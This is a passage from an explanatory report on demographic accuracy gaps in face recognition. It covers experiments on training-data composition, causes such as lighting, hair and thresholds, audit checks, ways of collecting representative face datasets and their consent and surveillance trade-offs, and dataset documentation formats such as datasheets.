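| Asian | 5.6% | 14.4% |
| Caucasian | 3.0% | 7.9% |
| Indian | 4.5% | 8.0% |

Removing a group also makes the training set a quarter smaller, which could raise errors for everyone. But error rates for the remaining groups rose by at most 1.3 percentage points, so most of the harm to the removed group came from the absence of its faces. This is the clearest evidence that composition can cause an accuracy gap.

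This experiment is much weaker evidence that equal shares would close the accuracy gap. With all four groups equally represented, the network still made nearly twice as many errors on Asian faces as on Caucasian ones. The sixteenth training set, MS1MV3, is 76% Caucasian and has about 91,000 people.

| Training set | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Standard deviation | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
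| Equal shares, 28,000 people | 5.2% | 5.6% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 1.13 | 1.9 |
| MS1MV3, 91,000 people | 3.3% | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 1.16 | 3.7 |

Kolla and Savadamuthu measured bias by the standard deviation of accuracy across groups, which was almost the same for both sets. The ratio of the highest to the lowest error rate was twice as large for the skewed set, but every group had fewer errors with that set, probably because it was much bigger. Error rates also did not follow each group's share of the data. The network did better on Indian faces, which made up only 2.6% of MS1MV3, than on African faces, which made up 14.5%.

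Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, compared 89 training sets that differed only in their mix of the same four groups. Each set had 5,000 people and 18 pictures per person. Equal shares did not give the most even accuracy. Raising the African share from 25% to 30% cut the variance in accuracy between groups from 13.5 to 8.2 and left average accuracy at about 75%.

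That improvement may be partly due to luck. Two of the other mixes differed in just 84 of their 5,000 people, yet their variances were 13.3 and 10.5. When nearly identical sets differ this much, the best of 89 will look better than it really is. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that equal shares are optimal, but it doesn't justify adopting 30% as a target.

Results for Asian faces also differed between the two studies. In Gwilliam's experiment, a network trained only on Asian faces judged 71.8% of Asian pairs correctly, while one trained only on Caucasian faces judged 76.4% correctly. In Kolla's, the figures were 89.2% and 77.7%. A mismatch in framing, which could easily be mistaken for an effect of race, may explain the difference. Gwilliam and colleagues found that Asian and Indian faces filled more of the picture in training than in testing, whereas Kolla and Savadamuthu cropped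 and aligned every face first.

Gwilliam and colleagues also compared two ways of adding 12,500 pictures to one group: adding five more pictures of each of 2,500 people already in the set, or adding ten pictures of each of 1,250 new people. Adding pictures of existing people raised accuracy more in all but one comparison. A group's share of the people in a training set is therefore not the only feature of its composition that matters.

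### Equal numbers of men and women

Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, trained networks 42 times, varying the shares of men and women. They used two training collections of web photographs and three loss functions, the formulas that score a network's mistakes during training. The next table shows how the best combination of training collection and loss function performed on white people in MORPH, a set of mugshot-style photographs. Each training set had about 22,500 people, and the false match rate was 1 in 100,000.

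| Women's share of training | Men's true matches missed | Women's true matches missed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.1% | 2.3% |
| 75% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| 25% | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| 0% | 0.5% | 5.1% |

With equal shares of women and men, the network missed women's matches more than three times as often as men's. The gap was smallest with 75% women, both here and in the other three test sets. (The researchers write in their abstract that a set with more men gives the smallest gap, but their tables and conclusion support the set with more women.) The gap narrowed mostly because the miss rate for men nearly doubled, while the rate for women fell only from 2.6% to 2.4%.

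Removing images of men to balance a dataset can also reduce accuracy for women. With the best loss function, the full datasets gave higher accuracy for both sexes than the balanced ones in six of eight comparisons. A developer who considered only the accuracy gap could easily choose a program that is less accurate for both sexes.

### Newer training methods and synthetic faces

Equal shares of each demographic group in the training data may fail to close the accuracy gap because ordinary training does little about the few pairs of different people whose similarity scores are high enough to cause false matches. In 2026, Linghu and colleagues designed a training method that targets those pairs. For each training face, it finds the ten most similar pictures of other people from the same demographic group and trains the network to move them further from that face.

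They also trained a network in the ordinary way on data with equal and unequal racial shares. The figures are Gini coefficients, so lower values mean more equal error rates. BFW (Balanced Faces in the Wild) is a second test set, with groups of equal size.

| Test set | False matches, equal shares | False matches, unequal shares | False non-matches, equal shares | False non-matches, unequal shares |
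|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFW | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| BFW | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

On BFW, using a dataset with equal shares of each demographic group made false matches much more even across groups, but false non-matches less so. The dataset with unequal shares was also larger, which may explain some of the difference.

The RFW figures for false matches deserve little weight. Across all the methods tested, they differ in steps of about 0.06, the change that one false match would cause if there were only about eleven in total. After training on equal shares, the new method lowered the RFW coefficient from 0.64 to 0.58, a difference of perhaps one false match. The BFW results are more persuasive, and suggest that the method helps but leaves substantial differences. The coefficient fell from 0.44 to 0.42 with a smaller network and from 0.64 to 0.34 with a larger one, and the share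 of true matches accepted rose slightly in both cases. After training on unequal shares, the coefficient fell from 0.82 to 0.66.

Developers could also control composition by using synthetic faces, in principle generating as many people from each group as they need. *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (Wu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested recognition networks trained on generated faces. Networks trained on its largest set, 12 million pictures of 300,000 invented people, averaged 94.93% accuracy on five standard tests, just above the 94.79% for CASIA-WebFace, a widely used set of real photographs. But networks trained on synthetic faces had larger demographic gaps than those trained on real ones.

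Wu and colleagues found that in several earlier synthetic datasets, images meant to show one person sometimes appeared to show different people, even of different sexes or races. This is a likely source of trouble because a network trained on such images learns to ignore differences that help tell people apart. Their own generator keeps identities more consistent, but it builds each face from the kind of feature vector that an existing recognition network produces. If that network separates people in some groups poorly, the generator may reproduce the weakness, whatever share of each group the developer chooses.

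### Skin tone, lighting and picture quality

If composition explains only part of a gap, the photographs may explain some of the rest. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes two experiments by Krishnapriya and colleagues that tested whether dark skin itself causes false matches. They studied only African-American men in MORPH, so that differences between races could not affect the results. They compared pairs of different men whose similarity scores just reached the threshold for a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 with pairs whose scores were ordinary.

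If darker skin caused false matches, the high-scoring pairs would include more dark-skinned men than the other pairs. The mix of skin tones hardly differed between them, whichever of the two networks was used. The second experiment, which used corrected colours and six raters instead of three, had the same result. However, almost none of the men had light skin, so the experiments could not compare dark skin with light.

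Lighting can still cause errors that look like an effect of skin colour. The collection had 150 pictures of one man, and software rated his skin mostly as types I to III, the lighter half of the scale. After colour correction, most ratings were between III and V. Overexposure had put bright highlights on his forehead, nose and cheeks. The contrast NIST found between mugshots and hurried border photographs also points to photography, because the same trained programs were tested on both sets, though the sets show different people.

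Kolla and Savadamuthu suggest that picture quality explains some of their results. Software gave the African training pictures an average quality score of 71.6 and the Asian ones 66.6, which might be why networks trained on African faces had the most even accuracy. Quality explains the test errors less well, because the African test pictures also had the highest average score, yet the network trained on equal shares of each group did worse on them than on Caucasian or Indian pictures. The researchers acknowledge that the quality software may have its own demographic bias.

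The choice of test pairs could also cause a gap. RFW uses the most difficult pairs of strangers within each group, and this selection may have been harsher for one group than for another.

### Make-up and hair

Klare and colleagues suggested that make-up makes women harder to recognise, because a woman may wear it in one picture and not the other. In their tests, men's and women's scores differed more for pairs of pictures of the same person than for pairs of different people, which fits this idea.

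Make-up is unlikely to be the whole cause. In *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020) found that women had lower similarity scores than men for two photos of the same person, and higher scores for photos of different people. Differences in make-up between photos could explain the first finding but not easily the second. The gap persisted when they used only neutral expressions, level heads or faces with no hair or hat over the forehead. It also persisted after they trained a network on equal numbers of men and women, although the later paper on gender balance reports that equal training had narrowed it.

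Beards create a comparable problem for men. *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced* (2024) describes networks trained on both clean-shaven and bearded pictures of each person. Using equal numbers of each did not reduce the differences in accuracy between facial hairstyles. Larger training sets raised accuracy for every hairstyle but left the differences in place. The effect of facial hair also differed between African-Americans and Caucasians. If beards are more common in one group's test pictures, a tester could mistake the effect of beards for a racial gap.

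Tracing an accuracy gap to hair or make-up matters because it suggests a different remedy from adding more women to the training set. It does not excuse the gap, because a passport gate would still reject women more often, even if the cause is their changing hairstyles.

### Ageing and thresholds

Differences in the time between photographs can also produce an accuracy gap that looks like a demographic effect. Suppose that, in both groups, a program misses 1% of true matches when the pictures were taken less than five years apart and 4% when they were taken further apart. If 80% of group A's pairs are less than five years apart but only 30% of group B's are, the program misses 1.6% of A's matches and 3.1% of B's. B's rate is nearly double A's only because more of its pairs are further apart in time. Comparing only pairs with similar intervals removes the gap.

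A single threshold can also turn a difference in scores into errors. Kolla and Savadamuthu reported accuracy with a separate threshold for each group and with one threshold shared by all groups. Sharing the threshold raised the average error rate from 4.6% to 4.9% for the network trained on all four groups, and from 8.3% to 13.4% for the network trained without African faces. Leaving out African faces therefore made the network worse at telling them apart, and their scores no longer fitted a threshold that suited the other groups.

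Choosing the threshold on one group alone hides an existing difference in scores between groups. Testing the threshold on every group reveals the difference and takes far less work than retraining, though retraining may reduce the difference.

### Checks an auditor can run

An auditor can separate many of these causes without access to the training data. The cheapest checks come first.

1. **Change the threshold.** Measure both error rates at the system's real threshold, then again with a separate threshold for each group that gives them all the same false match rate. If the groups now miss equal shares of true matches, the program separates them equally well and one group's scores are simply shifted. If a gap remains, the program is worse at recognising that group in these pictures.
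2. **Match the photographs.** Compare groups using pictures from the same cameras and sessions, with similar exposure, sharpness and framing. A gap that shrinks here calls for better photography.
3. **Match the time between pictures.** Use pairs with similar intervals and people of similar ages.
4. **Match appearance.** Compare people with similar hair, beards, glasses, make-up and head angles. Every round of matching discards people, so report how many remain. A gap may seem to vanish only because the sample has become too small to detect it.
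5. **Change the program.** Run software from several regions on the same pairs, along with an untrained method such as local binary patterns. If the gap reverses between developers, suspect their training data or tuning. If every program has it, including the untrained one, suspect the pictures or real differences in how similar the faces are.
6. **Change the test set.** For most of the language models that Öztürk and colleagues tested, the group with the most errors changed from one collection to the other. One collection had about 20 pictures or video frames in each set being compared, and the other about four. A gap that appears in only one collection may come from how its makers built it.
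7. **Retrain the program.** Keep the total numbers of people and pictures fixed, and change only one group's share, from none to an equal share and beyond. Train several times at each share, because two runs can differ by chance. If the group's errors fall as its share rises, by more than repeated runs differ from each other, composition is part of the cause. Only the developer can usually run this check, so a buyer has to ask for the results.

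## Collecting a more representative face dataset

For builders who need more faces from an underrepresented group, the web is the cheapest source, and most large collections come from it. Others have used official portraits, paid volunteers to take part, or generated faces with software. Each method reaches some people more easily than others, so each skews the dataset differently.

### Photographs from the web

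Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) became the standard test for recognising faces in everyday pictures. Huang, Ramesh and colleagues (2007) labelled each photograph with the name of the person shown. Their only condition for including a face was that the Viola-Jones detector, a widely used program for finding faces, had found it.

The pictures in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) came from online news stories, whose editors favoured politicians, athletes and film stars, most of them men. George W. Bush appears in 530 pictures, about 4% of the collection. In 2014 Hu Han and Anil Jain estimated that LFW was 77.5% male and 83.5% white. The dataset's website, *Labeled Faces in the Wild Home*, now carries a warning that "many groups are not well represented".

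UCF's *LFW*, a download page, gives the number of people in the dataset as 5,749. Only 1,680 of them have two or more pictures, so the other 71% are no use for measuring false non-matches. Those 1,680 are the people the news covered most, and they may be even less varied than the whole collection.

The face detector was a second filter. Viola-Jones detects faces by matching patterns of light and dark, such as eyes that are darker than the cheeks below them. It often misses turned or partly covered heads, and it may miss dark skin in an underexposed picture. If 10% of the people in the news belong to one group, and the detector finds 70% of their faces and 90% of everyone else's, the group's share of the dataset falls to 8%. If the builder keeps only people whom the detector found in both of two photographs, the share falls to 6.3%.

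Newer face detectors also miss some groups more often than others. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, tested several on photographs of volunteers. One, RetinaFace, found women's faces more reliably than men's, partly because bald heads are harder to detect. It did worst on African men with Fitzpatrick type II skin, while another detector, MTCNN, did worst on European men with type IV skin. Datasets collected from the same web pages with these two detectors would therefore leave out different people.

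Training requires many pictures of each person, so builders of larger collections often work from a list of celebrities and search the web for their pictures. Who is included then depends on who is famous. MS1MV3, the mostly Caucasian training set in Kolla and Savadamuthu's experiment, is a cleaned version of one such collection, MS-Celeb-1M. Celebrities also often wear make-up and pose in flattering light, as Baltsou, Sarridis and colleagues (2025) note in *Designing and Generating Diverse, Equitable Face Image Datasets for Face Verification Tasks*. A program may therefore do well on famous people from some group but fail on ordinary members of that group photographed in a passport booth.

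Scraping also leaves dataset builders without reliable information about the people shown. Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, argue that such datasets lack the information needed to test fairness thoroughly, and that neglect of privacy and bias has led to datasets being withdrawn. Xiang and colleagues compared 27 datasets used in fairness tests. Most of the 27 came from the web, and seven had been withdrawn by their makers.

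### Datasets built to correct the skew

Researchers and companies have built several datasets to include people whom web collections left out. The table lists six of the best known.

| Dataset | Source of the faces | Size | Groups | Who assigned the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, 2018 | Official portraits from six parliaments | 1,270 people | Two genders, six skin types | Researchers and a dermatologist |
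| Racial Faces in the Wild, 2018 | A celebrity collection | About 40,000 pictures of 12,000 people | Four races | Nationality records and software |
| Diversity in Faces, 2019 | Flickr | About a million pictures | Age, gender and skin colour | Mostly software |
| FairFace, 2019 | Mostly Flickr | 108,501 pictures | Seven races, two genders, nine age bands | Paid annotators, with help from a model |
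| Casual Conversations, 2021 | Videos of paid volunteers | 3,011 people | Age, gender and skin type | Volunteers for age and gender, annotators for skin type |
| FHIBE, 2025 | Paid volunteers' own photographs | 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people | Age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone | Volunteers |

Buolamwini and Gebru built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark for *Gender Shades* from portraits of members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries whose parliaments had relatively many women. A parliament publishes a portrait of every member, so obscure members are as easy to include as famous ones. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark, darker-skinned men 25.0%, lighter-skinned women 23.3% and lighter-skinned men 30.3%.

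This is a very even split for a method that takes so little work, but the benchmark has no Asian or Latin American parliament and few young adults. Most of the darker faces come from African parliaments and most of the lighter ones from Nordic parliaments, so differences between official photographers could look like effects of skin tone. The benchmark also has only one portrait per person, so it can't test face recognition.

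### Flickr photographs and the case against IBM

IBM's researchers tried to measure facial variety more precisely than race labels allow. *Diversity in Faces* (2019) describes ten schemes for coding a face, covering such things as the distances between facial features, contrast and pose. The researchers favoured schemes that gave continuous values instead of categories. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a catalogue of datasets, software did most of the labelling, but both software and human workers estimated age and gender.

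The researchers acknowledged that the Flickr users who had supplied the photographs were a skewed group. Better measurements could help a dataset builder find gaps in the collection, but the builder would still have to find people to fill them.

The photographs had Creative Commons licences, which allow copying under certain conditions. Such a licence gives the photographer's permission, not the pictured person's. Xiang and colleagues say that many dataset developers wrongly assume the licence also settles privacy concerns. In March 2019 NBC News reported that people in IBM's dataset did not know it contained their faces.

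In 2020, Illinois residents sued IBM over a face dataset meant to reduce bias, under a state law that requires companies to get written consent before collecting measurements of someone's face. A federal judge allowed the main claims to proceed. Related cases against Amazon and Microsoft, which had obtained the dataset, failed in 2022 because a judge found that the relevant conduct had not taken place mainly in Illinois.

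### Equal shares by race

*FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) used the same Flickr collection but selected pictures to balance seven racial groups. A classifier trained on FairFace was more accurate on new pictures than classifiers trained on earlier datasets, and its accuracy varied little across race and gender groups.

A dataset balanced by race may still be unbalanced across combinations of race and age. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) combined FairFace's nine age bands into five and found that the groups formed by race and age were unbalanced. FairFace's shares are also based on the number of pictures rather than people, and it doesn't label who is in each picture, so researchers can't use it to test face recognition.

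FairFace's racial shares also depend on how accurately its annotators guessed race from faces. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, asked 19 people to judge race from faces. They were right 89% to 97% of the time for White, Black and Asian faces but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces, which are three of FairFace's seven groups. Researchers now use FairFace's classifier to label other collections, so mistakes in its categories can spread to them.

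In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) tried to fill the remaining gaps by pooling FairFace with other public datasets. They aimed for equal shares across 189 combinations of age, race and gender, but found no usable data for a third gender. They then trained the same kind of gender classifier on each dataset. The table shows the share of women each classifier labelled correctly.

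| Group | Trained on FairFace | Trained on the pooled dataset |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 79.2% | 78.5% |
| Black women | 65.0% | 72.1% |
| East Asian women | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Indian women | 75.5% | 77.3% |
| Southeast Asian women | 80.7% | 79.0% |

The gap between the best and worst groups fell from 19.5 to 8.9 percentage points. Most of the reduction came from better results for Black women, but lower accuracy for East Asian women also contributed. The researchers appear to have tested each classifier on a held-out part of its own dataset, so some of the change may come from different test pictures.

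Wang, Deng and colleagues (2018) built *Racial Faces in-the-Wild*, a face recognition dataset with more than one picture of each person. They tested four commercial systems and four research algorithms on it and found racial bias. But they drew the faces from MS-Celeb-1M, so the dataset balances race only among famous people. Baltsou and colleagues object that its "Asian" category mixes East and Southeast Asians and that it lacks diversity across combinations of demographic groups. Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M in 2019, but researchers had already made many copies of it and derived datasets from it.

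### Paying people to take part

Dataset builders who recruit volunteers can ask for consent and for facts that a photograph doesn't show. The PAL team recruited people with a banner and paid them ten dollars each. Meta recruited on a larger scale for Casual Conversations, a set of videos described in *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (2021). Participants gave their own age and gender, and the labels also cover apparent skin type and lighting. Meta's researchers tested the five winning programs from a competition to detect faked videos, and all five did worse on people with darker skin.

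The researchers report even distributions over all their categories, but when Xiang and colleagues divided the dataset by gender, age and skin tone together, the 62 resulting groups ranged in size from 1 to 129. All the participants were in the United States. A second version has 5,567 people, nearly all from Asia and Latin America, and no videos from Africa or Europe.

Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) goes furthest on consent and payment. Xiang and colleagues hired companies to recruit adults around the world, who submitted up to ten photographs of themselves and reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. The median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage for the estimated time. Most of the pictures the companies delivered were not included in the released dataset.

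| Stage | Pictures |
|---|---|
| Delivered by the recruiting companies | 28,703 |
| Poor quality or outside the specification | −6,868 |
| Problems with consent or copyright forms | −5,855 |
| Small errors, offensive content and other reasons | about −40 |
| Signs that someone had submitted another person's picture | −3,848 |
| Other removals, probably mostly to even out the groups | about −1,770 |
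| Released | 10,318 |

Higher pay may have encouraged some of the fraud. The recruiting companies offered more for people who were hard to find, such as older adults, which gave others a reason to send in pictures of older strangers. The pictures the team removed as suspicious were more likely to show older people, lighter skin and people of European, American or Oceanian ancestry. Removing them was right, but it left even fewer pictures of groups that were already scarce.

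The team then checked 400 of the remaining 2,017 people by hand and found pictures of 14 of them online. If that 3.5% rate held for everyone else, more than 50 people could be in the dataset without their consent. Some may have posted their own pictures, so a match online does not prove fraud.

### Who a consent-based dataset leaves out

Sony's team wanted roughly equal numbers, about 40 people each, in 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, report that the final dataset had too many younger people and people of African and Asian ancestry, and too few older people and people with lighter skin. Africa supplied 44.7% of the pictures and Europe 4.4%, a reversal of the usual skew.

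The eligibility rules also limited who could take part. Volunteers had to answer two of three English questions correctly and own or borrow a fairly modern digital camera or phone. Sony also excluded residents of mainland China and of Illinois, California, Texas and Washington. It probably excluded the four states because they all have laws on biometric or personal data. Laws that protect people from unwanted data collection can therefore also keep them out of a dataset collected with consent.

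Volunteers can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. If they do, Sony removes their pictures, tells everyone who has downloaded the dataset to delete the old version, and tries to find replacements. Withdrawal cannot undo published results or software that others have derived from the data.

Pictures that people choose to submit are also less varied than those on the web. Xiang and colleagues measured this with the Vendi score, which roughly counts the effectively different pictures in a collection. FHIBE scored 70, compared with 29 and 42 for the two versions of Casual Conversations and between 86 and 151 for three web collections. Many programs did better on FHIBE than on web pictures, so a good result on it may not hold for a blurred or crowded scene.

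Anyone who uses FHIBE to test face recognition should leave out the pictures that show two volunteers. Sony assigned identity numbers to the people who submitted pictures separately from the companions who appeared with them, so one person may occasionally have two numbers. If a program correctly matched pictures of that person filed under different numbers, the test would count a false match.

The pictures cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal work and the data platform cost another $450,000. The total is about $380 per person in the released dataset, excluding the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. At that rate, the equal-shares training set of 28,000 people in Kolla and Savadamuthu's experiment would have cost more than $10 million. Developers can afford paid recruitment for a test set, but few will pay for it to get training data when they can scrape the web.

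### Setting quotas for 2,000 people

Setting quotas lets a dataset builder see these problems before recruitment starts. Suppose the builder has money to recruit 2,000 people in a city where groups A, B and C make up 70%, 25% and 5% of the population. The table compares proportional and equal quotas, assuming people are evenly spread across the finer divisions.

| Division | A, proportional | B, proportional | C, proportional | Each group, equal |
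|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole group | 1,400 | 500 | 100 | 667 |
| By sex | 700 | 250 | 50 | 333 |
| By sex and five age bands | 140 | 50 | 10 | 67 |
| By sex, age and three skin-tone bands | 47 | 17 | 3 | 22 |

With proportional quotas, the builder has ten women from C in each age band, too few to estimate their error rate reliably. Equal quotas raise that to 67 but make recruitment harder. A builder approaching people at random would need to meet about 13,300 to find 667 members of C, even if everyone agreed to take part. Recruiting at C's clubs or places of worship would be quicker but would over-represent people who go there.

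A compromise is to give each combination of group, sex and age band a minimum of 40 people. The 30 combinations then take up 1,200 places. The builder can share out the other 800 in proportion to the population, for totals of 960 people from A, 600 from B and 440 from C. The smallest combinations have 44 people instead of ten, and A still has the most.

The quotas must apply to combinations of group, sex and age. A builder who sets separate targets for each could meet all three with a dataset in which every member of C was young. It also helps to recruit extra people, because some will drop out or fail the checks. If this removes 20% of recruits from A and B and 40% from C, the builder has to recruit 1,200 people from A, 750 from B and about 733 from C to reach the planned numbers.

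### Synthetic faces

Image generators have a strong skew of their own, although they seem to avoid the cost of recruitment because a builder can request as many faces as each quota requires. Wei and colleagues asked eight generators, four Western and four Chinese, for a photorealistic portrait of a person, made 1,000 faces with each, and labelled them with FairFace's classifier. The table shows four of the generators, with "young" meaning under 40.

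| Source | Young | Female | Black | Young Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 78.5% | 36.0% | 8.8% | 1.9% |
| SANA | 100% | 95.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Kolors | 93.0% | 46.2% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Wan2.1 | 98.1% | 47.2% | 20.0% | 6.4% |
| World population, estimated | 62.7% | 49.7% | 16.9% | 5.3% |

Young Black women made up an average of 1.3% of the faces from the eight generators, a quarter of their estimated share of the world population. Only Wan2.1 exceeded that share. On average, 69% of the 24 combinations of age, gender and race had fewer than ten faces in 1,000, and older people were the most likely to be missing. The Chinese generators were broadly similar to the Western ones, and most of them also produced too many white faces. The world race figures are rough because the researchers mostly assigned each country to a single racial group.

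A careful dataset builder would specify the demographics of the faces they want. When Wei and colleagues specified gender, race and age, the classifier's labels mostly matched the request. The default skew is therefore a serious problem for someone who generates faces without specifying their demographics, but less so for someone who fills demographic quotas.

Detailed prompts work less well for rare features. Baltsou and colleagues report that the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 had trouble with albinism, Down's syndrome, vitiligo and dental braces. They tried 20 words or phrases for non-binary people and kept only four. They built a test set of 27,780 pictures of 926 invented people, using only descriptions that reliably produced the right result. This improves the labels but leaves out people whom the generators draw badly, much as a face detector leaves out people it cannot find.

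They then tested two recognition networks on the set and found differences between demographic groups. These differences are hard to interpret because an apparent recognition error may come from the image generator. If the generator has drawn one invented person inconsistently, a network that rejects the pair of pictures is counted as making a false non-match.

Wu and colleagues found wider gaps between groups after training on synthetic faces, and these gaps can be large. They compared a network trained on synthetic pictures of 10,000 invented people with one trained on about as many real pictures, from CASIA-WebFace. At a threshold that let through 10% of all pairs of different people, the network trained on real faces accepted between 98.8% and 99.8% of true matches in every group. The one trained on synthetic faces accepted 94.9% for white women but 82.2% for Asian women.

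The invented people are also too easy to tell apart. Real collections contain siblings and other relatives who look alike, whereas Wu and colleagues chose each invented face to be unlike the others. They suspect this is why networks trained on synthetic faces did no better than guessing on identical twins. A network trained on a large real collection was right 64% of the time.

Synthetic faces still raise the question of consent. Wu and colleagues trained their generator on four million photographs of about 200,000 people, a collection that its makers had gathered from the web. Wu's team removed generated faces that closely resembled anyone in the collection. This reduces the risk of copying a real person's face, but the generator still needed the original photographs.

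### Inclusion and surveillance

Collecting more face images from a group may reduce the errors that affect its members. It also takes their biometric data and may improve systems that some of them oppose.

The argument for inclusion is that police forces and border agencies already use face recognition software, some groups already suffer more of its errors, and leaving people out of a test doesn't protect them from those errors. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) argues that fair software requires data that reflects human diversity. Xiang and colleagues add that a developer without a suitable dataset may have to use scraped pictures, rely on private data that outsiders can't inspect, or not check for bias at all.

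Opponents see accurate surveillance as a harm in itself. In a 2017 essay, *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, the programmer Nabil Hassein argued that he had no reason to help the state recognise members of his community more easily. On this view, police could still use the software to track people at a protest even if they never misidentified anyone.

Fewer errors per search may not mean fewer errors overall. Suppose a police force runs 1,000 searches a year and 2% wrongly point to a Black person, or 20 people. Better training data halves the rate, but the force then trusts the software more and runs 3,000 searches, so the number rises to 30. It would have fallen to 10 if the number of searches had stayed the same. The effect of a more representative dataset therefore depends partly on how the police respond.

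The way faces are collected can also do harm. In 2019 the *New York Daily News* reported that contractors working for Google had sought out people with darker skin, including homeless people in Atlanta, and offered them five-dollar gift cards for scans of their faces. Some contractors said their managers had told them to hide the purpose of the scans. Google's aim of making its phones recognise all users equally well was reasonable, but contractors under pressure to fill a quota approached people who were in a poor position to refuse.

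Xiang and colleagues warn that collecting more pictures from marginalised groups can add to their "hypervisibility", and suggest first looking for a more specific cause of an accuracy gap. Three recognition networks were less accurate for people who use she/her pronouns, which the researchers traced to greater variation in hairstyle. A developer could make the software more robust to changes in hairstyle instead of recruiting more people from particular groups. This won't work for every gap, since leaving a group out of training entirely clearly raises the error rate for that group.

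Sony tries to limit the risk through its terms of use, which forbid training software on FHIBE except to detect or reduce bias. They also forbid using it to evaluate tools for law enforcement. This respects volunteers who do not want to help the police, but it also means that nobody may use FHIBE to look for bias in police software, where a false match can put someone in jail. NIST tests such software on mugshots, whose subjects did not volunteer and were not paid.

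Asking people to join a test set is easier to justify than asking them to join a training set. A test set needs far fewer people, so its builder can realistically pay them, explain the purpose and let them withdraw. But their consent covers only their own pictures. If the test helps a developer improve a surveillance system, the system will also recognise other members of their group more easily, including those who refused to take part. Only limits on how police and other agencies use the system can protect these people.

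## Documenting who is in a dataset

Much of what outsiders know about FHIBE's gaps, such as its shortage of older people, comes from a document that Sony published with the photographs. FERET had no such record, so researchers later estimated its composition by looking at the faces. A dataset's makers can easily record these facts while they still remember what they did, but some cannot be recovered years later.

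### Datasheets

Manufacturers supply each electronic component with a datasheet that lists its test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that dataset makers do the same by answering seven groups of questions.

| Group | Examples of the questions |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did the makers create the dataset, and who paid for it? |
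| Composition | What does each entry represent? Which groups of people does the dataset identify, and what share does each have? |
| Collection process | How did the makers choose the sample? Did the people know about it and consent? |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What did the makers remove or change? Did they keep the raw data? |
| Uses | What has the dataset been good for, and what should nobody use it for? |
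| Distribution | Who may have a copy, and under what licence? |
| Maintenance | Who corrects mistakes, and how will users learn that a version is obsolete? |

Gebru and colleagues want dataset makers to read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. If FERET's organisers had done this in 1993, they could have added lines for age and race to the release form.

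The researchers worded the questions so that "yes" or "no" would not be enough, and tried them out on product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them among the other sections.

The questions are meant for any kind of data, so they do not cover everything that matters in a face dataset. Its makers should also count the people as well as the pictures, report the size of combined groups such as Black women over 50, and say whether each label came from the person pictured, an annotator or software.

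### Shorter and more specialised formats

Bender and Friedman proposed data statements in 2018 for text and speech datasets. A data statement describes both the people who produced the data and those who labelled it. Dataset nutrition labels, modelled on food packaging, give a short standard summary. Data cards are also shorter than datasheets, and *MetaGAI* (2026) lists their main topics as the data's origin, collection, representativeness and ethics.

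Model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describe a trained model rather than a dataset. They are meant to report the model's accuracy separately for each demographic group and for combinations of groups, along with its intended use and limitations.

Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *CroissantMiner*, count 10 basic fields in the current version, such as name and licence, and 20 "responsible AI" fields. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) recommends using the responsible AI fields to record limitations, biases and sensitive information. Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML, three large websites that host datasets, all support Croissant, so a buyer could in principle search thousands of datasets for those that give their collection dates. But many of the fields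 hold free text. Software can easily check that the field for biases is filled in, but it is harder to check whether the text gives a count by person.

Each format could have exposed a problem in one of the older datasets, provided the makers had filled it in honestly.

| Format | Problem it could have exposed |
|---|---|
| Datasheet | FERET's team was not recording anyone's race, sex or age |
| Data statement | Nobody knows who guessed the race labels in FERET's colour release, or by what rules |
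| Nutrition label | The MIT Media Lab set had few Black or teenage faces |
| Data card | Labeled Faces in the Wild came from news stories, which mostly show famous men |
| Model card | The MIT students' first race classifier labelled no Asian faces correctly |
| Croissant | OpenML's copy of the UCI skin dataset calls its colour columns V1, V2 and V3 |

The UCI file lists blue first and red last, so a user who assumes the more common order of red, green and blue without checking the column names will swap red and blue.

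### A datasheet for the UCI skin dataset

People who did not make a dataset can also fill in a datasheet for it, even long after its release. The datasheet below covers the UCI Skin Segmentation dataset. It draws on the repository page by Bhatt and Dhall, their description that a user copied to OpenML in 2015, and what is known about FERET and PAL. "Unrecoverable" means that the answer is not in the public files or descriptions, though the makers may still have notes.

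| Question | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
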